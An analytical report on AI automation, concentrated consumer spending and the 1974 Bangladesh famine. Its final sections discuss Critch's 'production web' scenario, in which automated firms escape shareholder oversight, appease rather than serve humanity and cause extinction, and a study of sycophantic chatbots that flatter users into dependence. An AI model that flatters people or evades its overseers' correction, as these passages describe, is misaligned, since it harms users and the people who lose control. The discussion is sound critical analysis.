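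Chen compared wages across 22 groups of occupations between 2019 and 2023. Pay grew more slowly in the jobs most exposed to AI, but it had also done so between 2015 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. After allowing for the earlier trend, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. Employment growth showed no significant link with exposure to AI. These figures end in 2023, when AI could do much less than it can now, so we can infer little from them about the past three years.

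In March 2026, 70 percent of Americans told pollsters that AI would mean fewer jobs, up from 56 percent a year earlier, but economists are quite sceptical of mass joblessness, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* (2026). To detect the layoff trap, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest watching for falling profits during mass layoffs, especially in customer support, software and bank back offices. An ordinary recession would produce the same pattern, so researchers would also have to show that the layoffs followed automation.

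Early losses might not appear as layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite early signs that AI is affecting entry-level workers most, and Chen expects firms to stop filling vacancies before they dismiss staff. Graduates who aren't hired have less to spend, but no company counts them among its job cuts.

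## American consumer spending in 2025 and 2026: whose wants count

Total household spending was still growing in late 2026, so link 3 seems to have held so far. But the total can keep growing while most households fall behind, if a few rich ones buy more. Firms would still be selling to households, as the consumer-sovereignty argument requires, but what they ask AI to do would increasingly reflect the wants of a minority.

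Many news reports in 2025 suggested that this had already happened. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, estimated that the top tenth of earners accounted for 49.2 percent of consumer spending in the second quarter of that year, according to Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025). Zandi estimated their share three decades earlier at about 36 percent, according to Fox Business' *America's wealthiest households driving nearly half of consumer spending*.

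### How much the top tenth buys

Zandi infers each income group's spending from Federal Reserve data on its income, assets and debts, without asking people what they bought. He uses changes in assets and debts to estimate how much the group saved, and counts the rest of its after-tax income as spending. An error in income or saving therefore becomes an error in spending.

The first version had such an error, because it didn't fully allow for the higher taxes that rich people pay. After correcting it, Moody's put the top tenth's share at 45.8 percent for 2025, according to a Bloomberg article that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished. In *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*, Hoham and Yang applied a tax-adjusted version of the method to the top fifth of earners and found that this group accounted for 57 percent of spending between 2020 and mid-2025,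 up only modestly from 53 percent in the 1990s.

The main official source, the Consumer Expenditure Survey, uses interviews and spending diaries. Its estimate of the top tenth's share of spending in 2024, 22.9 percent, is half the Moody's figure and probably too low. Horwich (2026), in *Have U.S. consumers gone "K-shaped"?*, notes that the survey captures less than 60 percent of the consumer spending in the national accounts, partly because it excludes items such as employer-paid health care. People also forget what they spent on gambling and subscriptions, and the richest are the most reluctant to answer. Hoham and Yang found that the top fifth received about 47 percent of income in this survey, but 60 percent in a Federal Reserve survey that covers rich households better.

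The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Distribution of Personal Consumption Expenditures* describes an experimental series meant to fix these problems. Statisticians scale the survey answers up to the national totals and adjust the spending of the top 5 percent for underreporting. The top tenth's share is still only 25.7 percent for 2023, slightly below its level in 2000. The series ranks households by spending, adjusted for household size, instead of by income, which should if anything make the top tenth's share larger.

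| Estimate | Top tenth | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's, before the tax correction | 49.2% (mid-2025) | – |
| Moody's, after the tax correction | 45.8% (2025) | 60% (year to early 2026) |
| Hoham and Yang | – | 57% (2020 to mid-2025) |
| Experimental official series | 25.7% (2023) | – |
| Consumer Expenditure Survey | 22.9% (2024) | 38.9% (2025) |

The last figure in the table is calculated from the average spending of each income group in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026).

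The economist Antoine Levy has pointed out a problem with the Moody's figure. The top tenth receives only 30 to 37 percent of after-tax income on most estimates, and rich people save more of their income than others do, so the top tenth's share of spending should be smaller still. Equitable Growth's *U.S. income data for 2024* puts its share of after-tax income at 36 percent. If households together save 5 percent of their income, the top tenth would have to spend about a fifth more than its income to account for 45.8 percent of spending, and everyone else would have to save about a fifth of theirs. Rich people can spend the proceeds of selling shares, which don't count as income in the national accounts, but it's hard to believe that most other Americans save that much.

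The top 10 percent's true share of consumer spending is therefore probably around 30 percent. Zandi told Bloomberg, "I wouldn't die on the hill of the top 10% accounting for 45%". He was more confident that the share had risen significantly over the past 30 to 35 years, but the official series show almost no rise.

Sources also disagree about the past two years. Pringle (2026), in *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy*, reports Zandi's estimate that spending by the top fifth grew 4 percent after inflation in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while spending by the other 80 percent did not grow. But the gap is much smaller in a panel of 200,000 households that the New York Fed uses, where retail spending since 2020, not adjusted for inflation, had grown by 36 percent among the top third of earners and 29 percent among the bottom third.

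*Bessent said the K-shaped economy 'is over.' Here's what financial experts say* (PBS News, 2026) reports that by August 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was declaring the "K-shaped" economy over. In a K-shaped economy, rich households move up while the others move down. *The spending gap between wealthy and lower-income Americans may be narrowing* (Liebergen, 2026) describes new data that support Bessent, along with economists' warnings that people may be keeping up by borrowing.

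### Ten households with the same total

Firms decide what to make based on what people will pay for, so each household's wants count in proportion to its spending. Even the lowest estimate gives rich households a lot of weight. According to the survey's figures, the average household in the top tenth spends 2.7 times as much as the average household in the rest of the population. According to the Moody's figures, it spends 7.6 times as much.

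In a hypothetical economy, ten households together spend 100. Each spends up to 6 on basics such as food and rent, then up to 4 on comforts such as restaurant meals, and anything left on luxuries.

| Spending of the richest household | Spending of each of the other nine | Basics produced | Comforts produced | Luxuries produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 23 | 8.6 | 60 | 27 | 13 |
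| 46 | 6 | 60 | 4 | 36 |
| 64 | 4 | 42 | 4 | 54 |

In the second row, the richest household's share of spending is about what the survey gives the top tenth, and in the third it is about the Moody's figure. Although total spending is 100 in every row and households buy everything, restaurants lose nine tenths of their sales between the first row and the third, and yacht builders begin to find buyers. A restaurant chain that used AI to plan menus would stop doing so, and a yacht builder would start using AI to design hulls. Leontief's method would trace both uses to households.

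In the last row, nine households go without a third of their basics, although in the first row the economy could produce enough for everyone. Farmers and builders move to work that pays better, which leaves these households short even if nobody is hostile to them.

The example is harsher than reality in one respect, because rich and poor people often want the same things. Rich buyers can also pay for early versions of products that later become cheap. The first handheld mobile phone on sale, in 1983, cost almost $4,000, and most people in the world now have a much better one. This benefit depends on products getting cheaper as firms learn to make them, and a rich family buying a second home in a crowded city doesn't make homes cheaper for anyone.

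### Which customers firms court

Horwich reports that airlines and hotels have been promoting the boom in their premium fares and luxury brands, and that retailers describe a customer base splitting in two. By late 2025, Delta Air Lines earned about as much from premium seats as from its main cabin. In September 2025, the average price of a new car in the United States passed $50,000 for the first time, according to the price guide Kelley Blue Book.

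These are signs that firms are catering to customers who spend more, but they don't show how much of the change comes from the top tenth getting richer. Tariffs and a preference for large vehicles have also raised car prices. A premium seat takes up space that could hold economy passengers, but premium fares may cover enough of a flight's cost for the airline to keep a route it would otherwise drop.

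The AI boom may also affect who does the buying. The top fifth of earners own almost 90 percent of shares and mutual funds, and people tend to spend more when their shares rise. Zandi notes that shares in AI companies have soared. Some of the household spending that seems to provide solid support for the AI boom may therefore depend on investors' hopes for AI.

Hoham and Yang used a model of household saving to ask whether concentrated spending makes the economy more fragile. They compared an economy with America's 2022 level of inequality to one with its 1998 level. Bad returns on assets reduced total consumption slightly more in the more unequal economy, and trouble in the job market reduced it slightly less. Total spending is thus a poor warning sign of an AI layoff trap, because it might barely move if the people who lose their jobs were doing little of the buying.

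### Would business owners protect the middle class?

The restaurant owners in the ten-household example have a strong reason to want the other nine households to keep their incomes, but the food producers have no such reason until the last row. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models the political consequences of this difference under automation. In the model, people buy goods in a fixed order, starting with the most necessary, and take one unit of each until their money runs out.

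In Saint-Paul's model, anyone can make any good by an old method. For each good, one owner, called an oligarch, also has a modern method. It uses less ordinary labour per unit but needs a fixed team of skilled staff, so it is profitable only if enough people buy the good. Competitors using the old method keep the price at that method's cost, and the owner earns the difference between the two costs.

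AI then replaces the skilled staff, who were the middle class. Each owner saves money by using it, but once all the owners do, everyone earns the same basic wage. Makers of necessities sell as much as before at lower cost. Makers of what Saint-Paul calls luxuries lose their market. These are goods that only a middle class could afford in large numbers, such as family cars rather than yachts.

The government can tax profits and share the money equally as a basic income. Suppose each worker earns 10, every good sells for 1, and the modern method costs 0.5 per unit. If the tax rate is τ, the number of goods n that a worker can afford is

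n = 10 + 0.5τn, so n = 10 / (1 − 0.5τ)

The first equation has n on its right side because workers spend the basic income on more goods, and the government can also tax the profits their makers earn. Profits in the table are per worker and after tax.

| Tax on profits | Basic income | Goods each worker buys | Profit of the maker of good 5 | Profit of the maker of good 12 | Profit of all makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
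| 0% | 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 33% | 2 | 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 13.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.3 |

Good 5 might be bread and good 12 a car. Saint-Paul assumes that only the owners have political power. If the carmaker decided alone, it would choose a tax of one third of profits, just enough for workers to afford cars. The baker would choose no tax. If the government were too weak to collect that much, a carmaker that was profitable before AI would prefer to block AI and keep the skilled jobs. Saint-Paul calls this "post-Fordism", after the popular story about Henry Ford's wages.

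The result changes if all the owners lobby. Each owner offers politicians up to the amount it would gain from its preferred policy, so the policy with the highest total profit wins. A tax of one third takes 2 from the owners. Workers spend that 2 on two more goods, but only 1 returns to the owners as profit. As a group, the owners lose 1 by paying people to be customers, as Ford would have done. The bakers therefore outbid the carmakers, and the outcome is AI with no basic income.

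Whether makers of middle-class goods are allies of the middle class depends on taxes. If bakers expect high taxes once AI arrives, they oppose AI. Carmakers are then more likely to support it, since a generous basic income would give them customers. Saint-Paul's earlier slides, *Artificial Intelligence, The Collapse of the Middle Class, and Oligarchy* (2024), add that lobbying can also keep AI blocked if owners value keeping their companies alive beyond the profit they earn.

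In this model, a "collapse" leaves everyone with a job and everything sold, but much of the work is done for the owners. In the row with no tax, making ten goods for each worker takes only half of the available labour. The other half makes things for the owners, who spend their profits of 5 on them. Saint-Paul can still ignore the owners when working out which goods have a mass market, because they are so few and buy so many different things. A tax of one third would reduce their share of the labour to 40 percent.

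Two assumptions matter a great deal: workers have no vote, and AI replaces only skilled staff, leaving the basic wage at 10. In a democracy, workers would presumably vote for the tax. If AI also pushed the basic wage down to 7, the makers of goods 8, 9 and 10 would lose their customers too, and would then have a reason to support a basic income.

### Galbraith and Hayek on where wants come from

Link 4 can also fail for people with plenty of money, if what they buy does them little good. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that producers in a rich country create many of the wants they satisfy, through advertising and by giving neighbours something to envy. He called this the dependence effect. If a want exists only because firms are making the product, he argued, it can't be urgent, and satisfying it is a poor reason to produce more. He thought rich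 countries should spend more on public services instead.

The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (Hayek, 1961). He accepted that we learn most of our wants from other people, and that perhaps only food, shelter and sex are innate. But he argued that it would be absurd to conclude that literature is worth little because nobody wanted Jane Austen's novels before novels existed, or because schools deliberately create a taste for it.

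Hayek also distinguished between influencing wants and determining them. He argued that each producer tries to persuade us, but so do its rivals, and the example of other consumers influences us more than any producer does. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusion would have some force if a producer could determine what people want.

Hayek was right that the origin of a want doesn't settle its value. His reply is weaker where it assumes that no producer can determine what a particular person wants. In 1961 an advertiser showed everyone the same poster and waited to see whether sales rose. A social media company can now show each user something different, measure the response within seconds, and adjust. Users can still choose other apps, so the company doesn't control what they want, but it comes closer than any producer Hayek had to consider.

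Neither man offered a way to tell whether a given purchase makes someone better off. The purchase can't be the evidence, because the dispute is over whether purchases show that people are better off.

### What happens when people stop

One way to test whether consumers' choices make them better off is to pay people to give up a product and see how they feel. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid a randomly chosen group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, some of which the users spent with friends and family. They knew less about the news but reported being slightly happier, by about 0.09 standard deviations. After the payments ended, they still used Facebook less than the comparison group.

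Yet before the experiment, the typical user had asked for about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks, even though using it made people slightly less happy on average. The study shows that heavy use is weak evidence of benefit. It doesn't show that Facebook is worthless, because the effect is small and some users surely lost by leaving. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use.

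People can also be stuck with a product because everyone else uses it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed. The average was $59. But the students would pay an average of $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave together. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. The $28 suggests that many students would prefer a world without TikTok and stay mainly because they don't want to be left out, although the $59 alone would imply that TikTok makes them better off. One student can't get everyone to leave by closing an account, just as one firm can't end the layoff trap.

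There is less evidence on AI products, but some of it points the same way. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either tended to take their side or didn't. Those who got the flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again.

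The researchers measured these effects soon after the conversation, and people may learn to discount flattery. But Hayek's protection, the freedom to choose a rival's product, doesn't help much if people prefer the version that harms their friendships. A company that judged its chatbot by whether users came back would choose the flattering version.

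## The Bangladesh famine of 1974: needs without purchasing power

In the autumn of 1974, a great many farm labourers in Bangladesh and their children starved because they could not afford the rice that traders had for sale. Their situation differed from that of students with TikTok accounts, who can pay for what they want, whether or not it does them good.

Nobody knows how many people died. The official figure of 26,000 is hard to believe, because at the worst point more than four million people a day were eating at relief kitchens. Amartya Sen's *Poverty and Famines* (1981) cites one estimate of 80,000 to 100,000 deaths within a few months in the district of Rangpur alone, and another of about a million in the whole country by January 1975, with half a million more over the following year. Hossain's *Theorising the politics of famine* (2025) also puts the toll at around 1.5 million, or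 2 percent of the population.

### More food per person than in the years around it

The obvious explanation for a famine is that a country has run out of food. Sen's figures for Bangladesh suggest the opposite.

| Year | Rice harvest (million tons) | Grain available per person per day (ounces) |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 10.4 | 14.9 |
| 1972 | 9.7 | 15.3 |
| 1973 | 10.5 | 15.3 |
| 1974 | 11.8 | 15.9 |
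| 1975 | 11.5 | 14.9 |

Local shortages don't explain the famine either. It was worst in Mymensingh, Rangpur and Sylhet, and all three districts had more grain per person than the year before. Harvests fell in only two of the country's 19 districts, and those two had 8 percent of the people who ate at the relief kitchens. Sen acknowledges that the government sent extra grain to the famine districts, but their own harvests had also grown.

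### What a person can command

Sen's explanation, the entitlement approach, starts from what each person owns and what they can exchange it for. A barber owns a skill and must sell haircuts to buy food. If customers stop coming, or the price of rice doubles, the barber may go hungry even though the shops hold as much rice as ever.

In the simplest version, let x be the list of everything a person owns, including their ability to work, and let p be the list of prices. The person can obtain any bundle of goods y that costs no more than their possessions would fetch:

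p·y ≤ p·x

If m is the cost of the cheapest adequate diet, the person starves, unless someone gives them food, when

p·x < m

For a landless labourer, the left side is little more than the daily wage times the number of days of work. The country's total food supply isn't part of the condition and matters only through its effect on prices, wages and the chance of finding work. Sen's fuller version adds what people can grow for themselves and what the state owes them. The approach also assumes that people respect property. A starving labourer had no right to the rice in a merchant's store, and Sen writes that "the law stands between food availability and food entitlement."

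By Sen's figures, which cover only people who found work, a day's farm wage bought about 2.3 kilograms of rice in October 1973 and 1.3 kilograms a year later. At the average consumption of the time, the first amount would feed a family of five and the second fewer than three people. Most of the fall came after June 1974. Between June and October, the amount of rice a day's wage could buy fell by 42 percent nationally, by 58 percent in Rangpur and Sylhet, and by 70 percent in Mymensingh, where money wages fell by almost a third while the price of rice more than doubled.

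The Bangladesh Institute of Development Studies recorded deaths by occupation in a group of villages during the famine months.

| Occupation | Deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| Transport | 100 |
| Wage labour | 88 |
| Trade | 53 |
| Farming | 38 |
| Other | 29 |
| Service | 16 |
| All | 47 |

Farmers could eat what they grew, and so could sharecroppers, who received part of the crop instead of a money wage. Labourers, boatmen and other transport workers had to sell their work before they could eat. Even a little land made a large difference. Households with less than half an acre were 4½ times as likely to end up at a relief kitchen as those with between half an acre and an acre, and 165 times as likely as those with five acres or more.

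### From the floods to the relief kitchens

Labourers were losing purchasing power before the floods. *Professor Amartya Sen and the 1974 Bangladesh Famine* (1999) traces the famine back to 1972, when inflation rose sharply and wages only partly caught up. Between December 1973 and April 1974 alone, the price of rice rose by 69 percent.

The Brahmaputra began flooding at the end of June and crossed the danger level repeatedly until September. In one village that Sen cites, the two months from mid-June normally provide more than a quarter of the year's work in the fields, and the month from mid-September provides hardly any. The floods therefore took away the wages that labourers would have lived on during the slack season. They also washed away part of the summer rice crop and damaged young plants for the main winter crop, which farmers would not harvest until November at the earliest. So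 the floods destroyed jobs immediately, but much of the food they destroyed would not have been available until the winter.

Ravallion (1996) reports in *Famines and Economics* that newspaper stories about flood damage pushed up the current price of rice. Anyone storing grain who expected a poor harvest had a reason to sell later. Newspapers also described panic buying. The price rose by another 78 percent between July and October.

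This example uses invented numbers to show how these events combined. Each group spends a fixed sum on rice, and the price adjusts until all the rice on sale is sold.

| Situation | Sacks on sale | Labourers spend | Others spend | Price per sack | Labourers get | Others get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the floods | 100 | 40 | 60 | 1.00 | 40 | 60 |
| Labourers lose half their pay | 100 | 20 | 60 | 0.80 | 25 | 75 |
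| Traders also hold back 30 sacks | 70 | 20 | 60 | 1.14 | 17.5 | 52.5 |
| Other households also stock up | 70 | 20 | 90 | 1.57 | 12.7 | 57.3 |

Lost wages alone would have made rice cheaper, which would have partly offset the loss. The price rose while labourers were earning less only because of hoarding and demand from buyers with money to spare. In the last row, labourers buy less than a third as much rice as before, although the harvest is unchanged.

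A government with large stocks could have sold grain to bring the price down. But Bangladesh imported less than a fifth as much grain in September and October 1974 as in the same months of 1973. The United States had held up food aid because Bangladesh was selling jute sacks to Cuba. By Hossain's account, the United States agreed to send food only after the last sacks had left in October. Ravallion thinks traders held on to their rice partly because they doubted the government could steady the market.

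The government declared a famine in late September, and its kitchens were fully running in early October, more than three months after the first floods. Some kitchens gave each person only 200 or 300 calories a day, and one observer thought people might burn more than that walking there and back.

The government had some grain, but nearly 60 percent of its rations in 1974 went to townspeople, who were less than 9 percent of the population. Hossain argues that it didn't dare take rations away from the urban middle classes, because their anger threatened it far more than the anger of starving villagers did.

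### Was there really enough rice?

Elahi (2016), in *Amartya Sen, FAD and the 1974 Famine in Bangladesh*, argues that Sen's supply figures are too weak to support his conclusion. Sen's series starts in 1971, during the war of independence, when officials could hardly have measured fields, and Bangladesh had no central statistical bureau until August 1974. Both are good reasons to distrust small differences between years, such as the rise from 15.3 to 15.9 ounces.

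Some of Elahi's other objections fail. Sen's table shows food per person in Patuakhali falling by 35 percent, but Elahi dropped the minus sign and found it absurd that food per person rose when the harvest there fell by a third. Elahi also points out that imports appear far larger in one of Sen's tables than in another. Most of that gap disappears if about a tenth of the harvest was used for seed and animal feed or wasted.

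The timing of the harvests is a more serious problem. Sen's total for 1974 includes the winter crop that farmers brought in around the start of the year. Sen notes that counting the next winter's crop instead turns 1974 from the best year of its period into a poor one. In October, people were living on what remained of earlier harvests, and how much of that reached the market depended on what its owners expected from the next harvest.

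People had reason to expect a shortage, because floods had destroyed about 1.4 million tons of rice, around 12 percent of a normal year's output. But Crow's *US Policies in Bangladesh* explains that harvests are sometimes large even in years of heavy flood losses, because the rain that floods low fields can be ideal for higher ones. The winter crop was less than 5 percent smaller than the previous year's, which had been unusually large.

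Storing rice before a bad harvest can save lives because it leaves more to eat later. Ravallion found that owners stored too much, given what they could have known about the damage. In the week or two before the new crop arrived, prices fell almost as sharply as they had risen, and Ravallion concludes that there was enough rice to avoid famine if sellers had spread it better over time. Quddus and Becker (2000), in *Speculative Price Bubbles in the Rice Market and the 1974 Bangladesh Famine*, found some support for a bubble, in which each buyer pays more because they expect others to pay even more. In their model, a bubble can form even when traders are well informed.

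Ravallion also compared monthly deaths with wages in one area where researchers were recording deaths carefully. From 1974 to 1976, deaths were about 6 percent higher when a day's wage bought 10 percent less rice. Outside the famine months, the relationship was half as strong and could have been due to chance. Floods also spread disease, so low wages may not have caused all the extra deaths. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if people can survive a loss of income until they have almost nothing left to cut.

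Sen's account needs amending because food supply mattered more than the annual totals suggest. Fear of a future shortage raised prices, and the government had little grain to hand out. Osmani (1993), in *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*, argues that this doesn't contradict the approach, since a shortage is one of the ways people lose their command over food. That is right, but it makes "famine is a failure of entitlement" close to true by definition, like Hutt's broadest version of consumers' sovereignty. The useful part of Sen's work is its explanation of who starves and why. The country's total rice supply doesn't explain why wage labourers died at more than twice the rate of farmers in the same villages.

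### What the sellers responded to

In 1812, as famine was developing in Gujarat, the governor of Bombay refused to send food there, citing Adam Smith's argument for leaving such matters to the market. Sen replies that Smith's argument is about how efficiently traders meet market demand, and that it doesn't cover the needs of people who can't afford food.

The rice traders of 1974 responded to their customers. They sold to households, as link 2 of the consumer-sovereignty argument requires, and stored rice because they expected households to pay more for it later. But link 3 had broken for the labourers, so traders had no commercial reason to respond to their needs. Link 4 failed as a result. The people who needed rice most were buying the least, and the rising price reflected how much other people would pay.

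High prices did not draw in enough rice to correct this, nor did low wages draw in enough employers. Extra rice would have helped by lowering the price, but Ravallion reports that trade between districts worked badly during the famine. A labourer with no work could not have bought rice even at half the price. Farmers whose fields were under water had little use for cheap labour, and Ravallion adds that badly fed people get less work done, which makes them less attractive to hire just when they most need a wage. Labourers' purchasing power began to recover in November, when the busy season started and prices fell, too late for those who had already died. The recovery came from the farming calendar rather than from any profit to be made by feeding or hiring the hungry.

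Economists wouldn't necessarily call this a market failure. They consider a market efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing, and Ravallion notes that people can starve in an efficient market, because feeding them would make someone else worse off.

In 1984 floods again destroyed about 1.5 million tons of rice, but Bangladesh avoided a famine. Hossain credits changes made after 1974, including public grain reserves, warning systems, aid aimed at poor people, a freer grain trade and more investment in farming. The famine had helped discredit the government, and army officers murdered its leader in August 1975. Later rulers feared repeating that government's mistake, so unlike the rice traders, they had a political reason to care whether landless labourers could eat.

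The comparison with AI is loose. Nobody could grow more rice between August and October, whereas automation may make many goods cheaper and more plentiful. Rich countries also pay benefits to people without work. Sen thought that these payments, rather than high average incomes, prevent famines there. He also thought that a country is most vulnerable when many people live on wages but it does not yet have social security. If AI removed most wages, as in the worst outcomes of the layoff trap, people's ability to afford necessities would depend largely on whether benefits grew to replace the lost pay, however much the automated firms produced.

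## Automated firms that trade with one another: the production web debate

Automated firms might need no human customers at all if they could sell everything to one another, whereas the rice traders of 1974 lost their poorest customers but still needed the others. In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch told a story about such firms in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In the story, the firms sell mostly to each other, their output goes into producing more, and hardly anyone earns a wage. People eventually die out, although nobody wanted this and no single AI system seized power.

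### The production web

The story begins with software that helps managers by analysing a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommending more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff and even settle disputes without them. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts the software, and in some firms it replaces the chief executive.

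The most automated firms negotiate fastest, so they do more and more business with each other. A small economy forms among mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls this network the production web, and it can run without input from outside companies. One member develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers receive very generous retirement packages.

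For a while people do well, because the web sells them a wealth of goods at very low prices. But the firms are not really working for them. Each firm's goal is loosely described as "maximising production", but the firm is actually steered by a large, opaque network of parameters that developers tuned early on for good business results. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Courts can't help either, because competition policy targets harm to consumers, and consumers are getting cheap goods.

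By the time people agree that the firms threaten their survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them for basic needs. The firms no longer have to please anyone. Less and less of what they do benefits people, and they gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

Critch then varies the story. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand regular reports on what the firms spend and why. Some countries relax these rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries do the same or lose importance. Shutting the web down would by then mean a civil war against the firms and the people who depend on them, so no government does it.

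Every version ends the same way because competitive pressure to produce drives them all. If one company or AI system held back, another would take its place. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process" and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if one person wanders off.

An economist who studied household purchases during the years of cheap goods would find all four links of the consumer-sovereignty argument intact, because people with good pensions buy what they like and firms compete to supply it. The economist couldn't tell from the sales figures that the firms could manage without those sales. But the story doesn't explain why the firms' owners get so little out of them.

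### Why would a firm turn against its shareholders?

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, pressed this point in the comments under Critch's essay. Suppose a firm's AI does what the shareholders want. It will still automate everything, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as any rival. Christiano asked at what point such a firm would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. Competition may force it to invest heavily, but people also invest heavily today, mostly to get things they want later, and heavy investment doesn't determine what a society will do with the proceeds.

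He also found the ending odd. While people run out of food and air, the firms still build and power factories. An AI that worked for people who need to breathe would put at least as much effort into securing oxygen.

Critch answered that boards would give up control themselves to keep pace. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly, and the directors correct it when it strays from what they want. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act with fewer meetings. When it warns that its decisions will suit the directors less well, they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree on it, partly because competition law discourages such agreements. The firms in the AI layoff trap have the same problem, since each would gain if all of them automated less.

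Christiano replied that this chief executive is simply misaligned, meaning that it doesn't do what the people it works for want. An AI that keeps its owners happy with each decision while moving further from what they really want is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. An AI that takes someone's property and returns it only under daily supervision is also a clear case. Several commenters also wondered why the automated executives, if they were at all loyal, wouldn't warn their boards of the danger and negotiate a way out with each other.

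Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. He pointed out that 0.9999 is very close to 1, but multiplying it by itself a million times gives practically zero. This resembles Scott Alexander's worry about a hundred layers of suppliers, each making slight errors. The usual answer to that worry was that customers complain and suppliers correct their mistakes. In Critch's story, the boards have given up the meetings at which they would have complained, so small errors could add up.

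*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same temptation in economic terms. Each firm gains by using AI whose work nobody has verified, so the market drifts towards a "Hollow Economy" in which measured activity grows explosively but humans have little control. The paper's proposed remedies include shared systems for checking AI's work and proper pricing of legal liability. If firms had to pay for the damage their unsupervised AI caused, they would have less reason to drop human oversight such as board meetings.

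Critch also needed to explain why the firms in the web would look after each other better than they look after their owners. He suggested that the parts of each firm in charge of production would become very good at cooperating across firms, and would eventually overwhelm the people they worked for. Christiano asked for an example, arguing that if American widget makers shared their methods freely with Chinese ones, they would lose money and rivals that charged for their methods would grow faster. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is plausible, but a firm that served its shareholders faithfully would sign the same deal, so the example doesn't show how shareholders lose out.

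On the whole, Christiano's argument is stronger. Competition explains why firms automate and invest, but the owners lose their profits only if the AI systems stop passing them on. The production web scenario therefore depends on AI that is at least somewhat misaligned, which makes it less novel than it first appears, though not necessarily less likely. Critch's main contribution is to explain why owners might knowingly accept such AI.

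### Share value and the people who own shares

Another commenter objected that a firm can raise its share price in ways that harm its shareholders. It might pollute the water they drink, trap customers, including some shareholders, in a costly dependence on its products, or ruin a competitor whose shares they also hold.

Suppose a company earns an extra $10 million by polluting a town's water, which does $50 of harm to each of the town's million residents, or $50 million in total. A resident who owns 1 percent of the company gains $100,000 and loses $50, so that resident will vote for the pollution. If all million residents owned equal shares, each would gain $10 and lose $50, and they would vote against it. So even an AI that followed shareholders' votes perfectly could do a lot of damage if a few people owned most of the shares.

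### How much does it cost to keep serving people?

Critch's second answer to Christiano was that entities that plan only to acquire more resources tend to outcompete those that care about other things, such as people having good relationships with their children. An owner who spends money on people has less to reinvest and eventually owns a smaller share of the economy.

Christiano accepted the direction of this effect but thought it was far too slow to matter. If everyone else saves 99 percent of their income and one person saves 95 percent, he estimated, that person's share of the world will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. The fall may be smaller still. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate s, the person's wealth multiplies by

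10,000^(s/0.99)

| Saving rate | Wealth multiplies by | Share of the world's wealth (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 |
| 95% | about 6,900 | 69 |
| 75% | about 1,070 | 11 |
| 50% | about 105 | 1 |
| 25% | about 10 | 0.1 |

Someone who saves 95 percent of their income loses hardly any of their share. But Christiano put the world's saving rate at about 25 percent, and someone saving at that rate loses almost all of it. A billionaire can live very well on 5 percent of their income, but a former factory worker whose stocks bring in $20,000 a year can't. So continuing to serve people costs little if they are very rich, or if a rich society pays for everyone out of a small part of its wealth and invests the rest. Christiano had the whole society in mind, and noted that taxes usually move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

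Critch still thought that ruthlessness could be an advantage early on. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group of businesses in one culture adopts harsher and more efficient methods, too gradually for its leaders to react. That culture gets ahead of the other, which then copies the methods or invests in the businesses that use them. Christiano asked what gave those businesses their advantage, if it wasn't a higher saving rate or a willingness to use misaligned AI. Critch's answer is a better explanation of why such methods spread than of why they give businesses an advantage.

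Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that governments would let it go so far. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produce a large part of the world's output and dominate AI and computing even more. They already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that the leaders too were going to die. Shulman compared the situation to nuclear weapons, which rival states have avoided using on each other, though he allowed that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks. Critch put the chance of a race to extinction between two or more cultures this century at 10 percent or more, compared with at most about 3 percent for a takeover by a single system. These were personal judgements from 2021, and the exchange gives no basis for calculating them.

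### Relative and absolute loss

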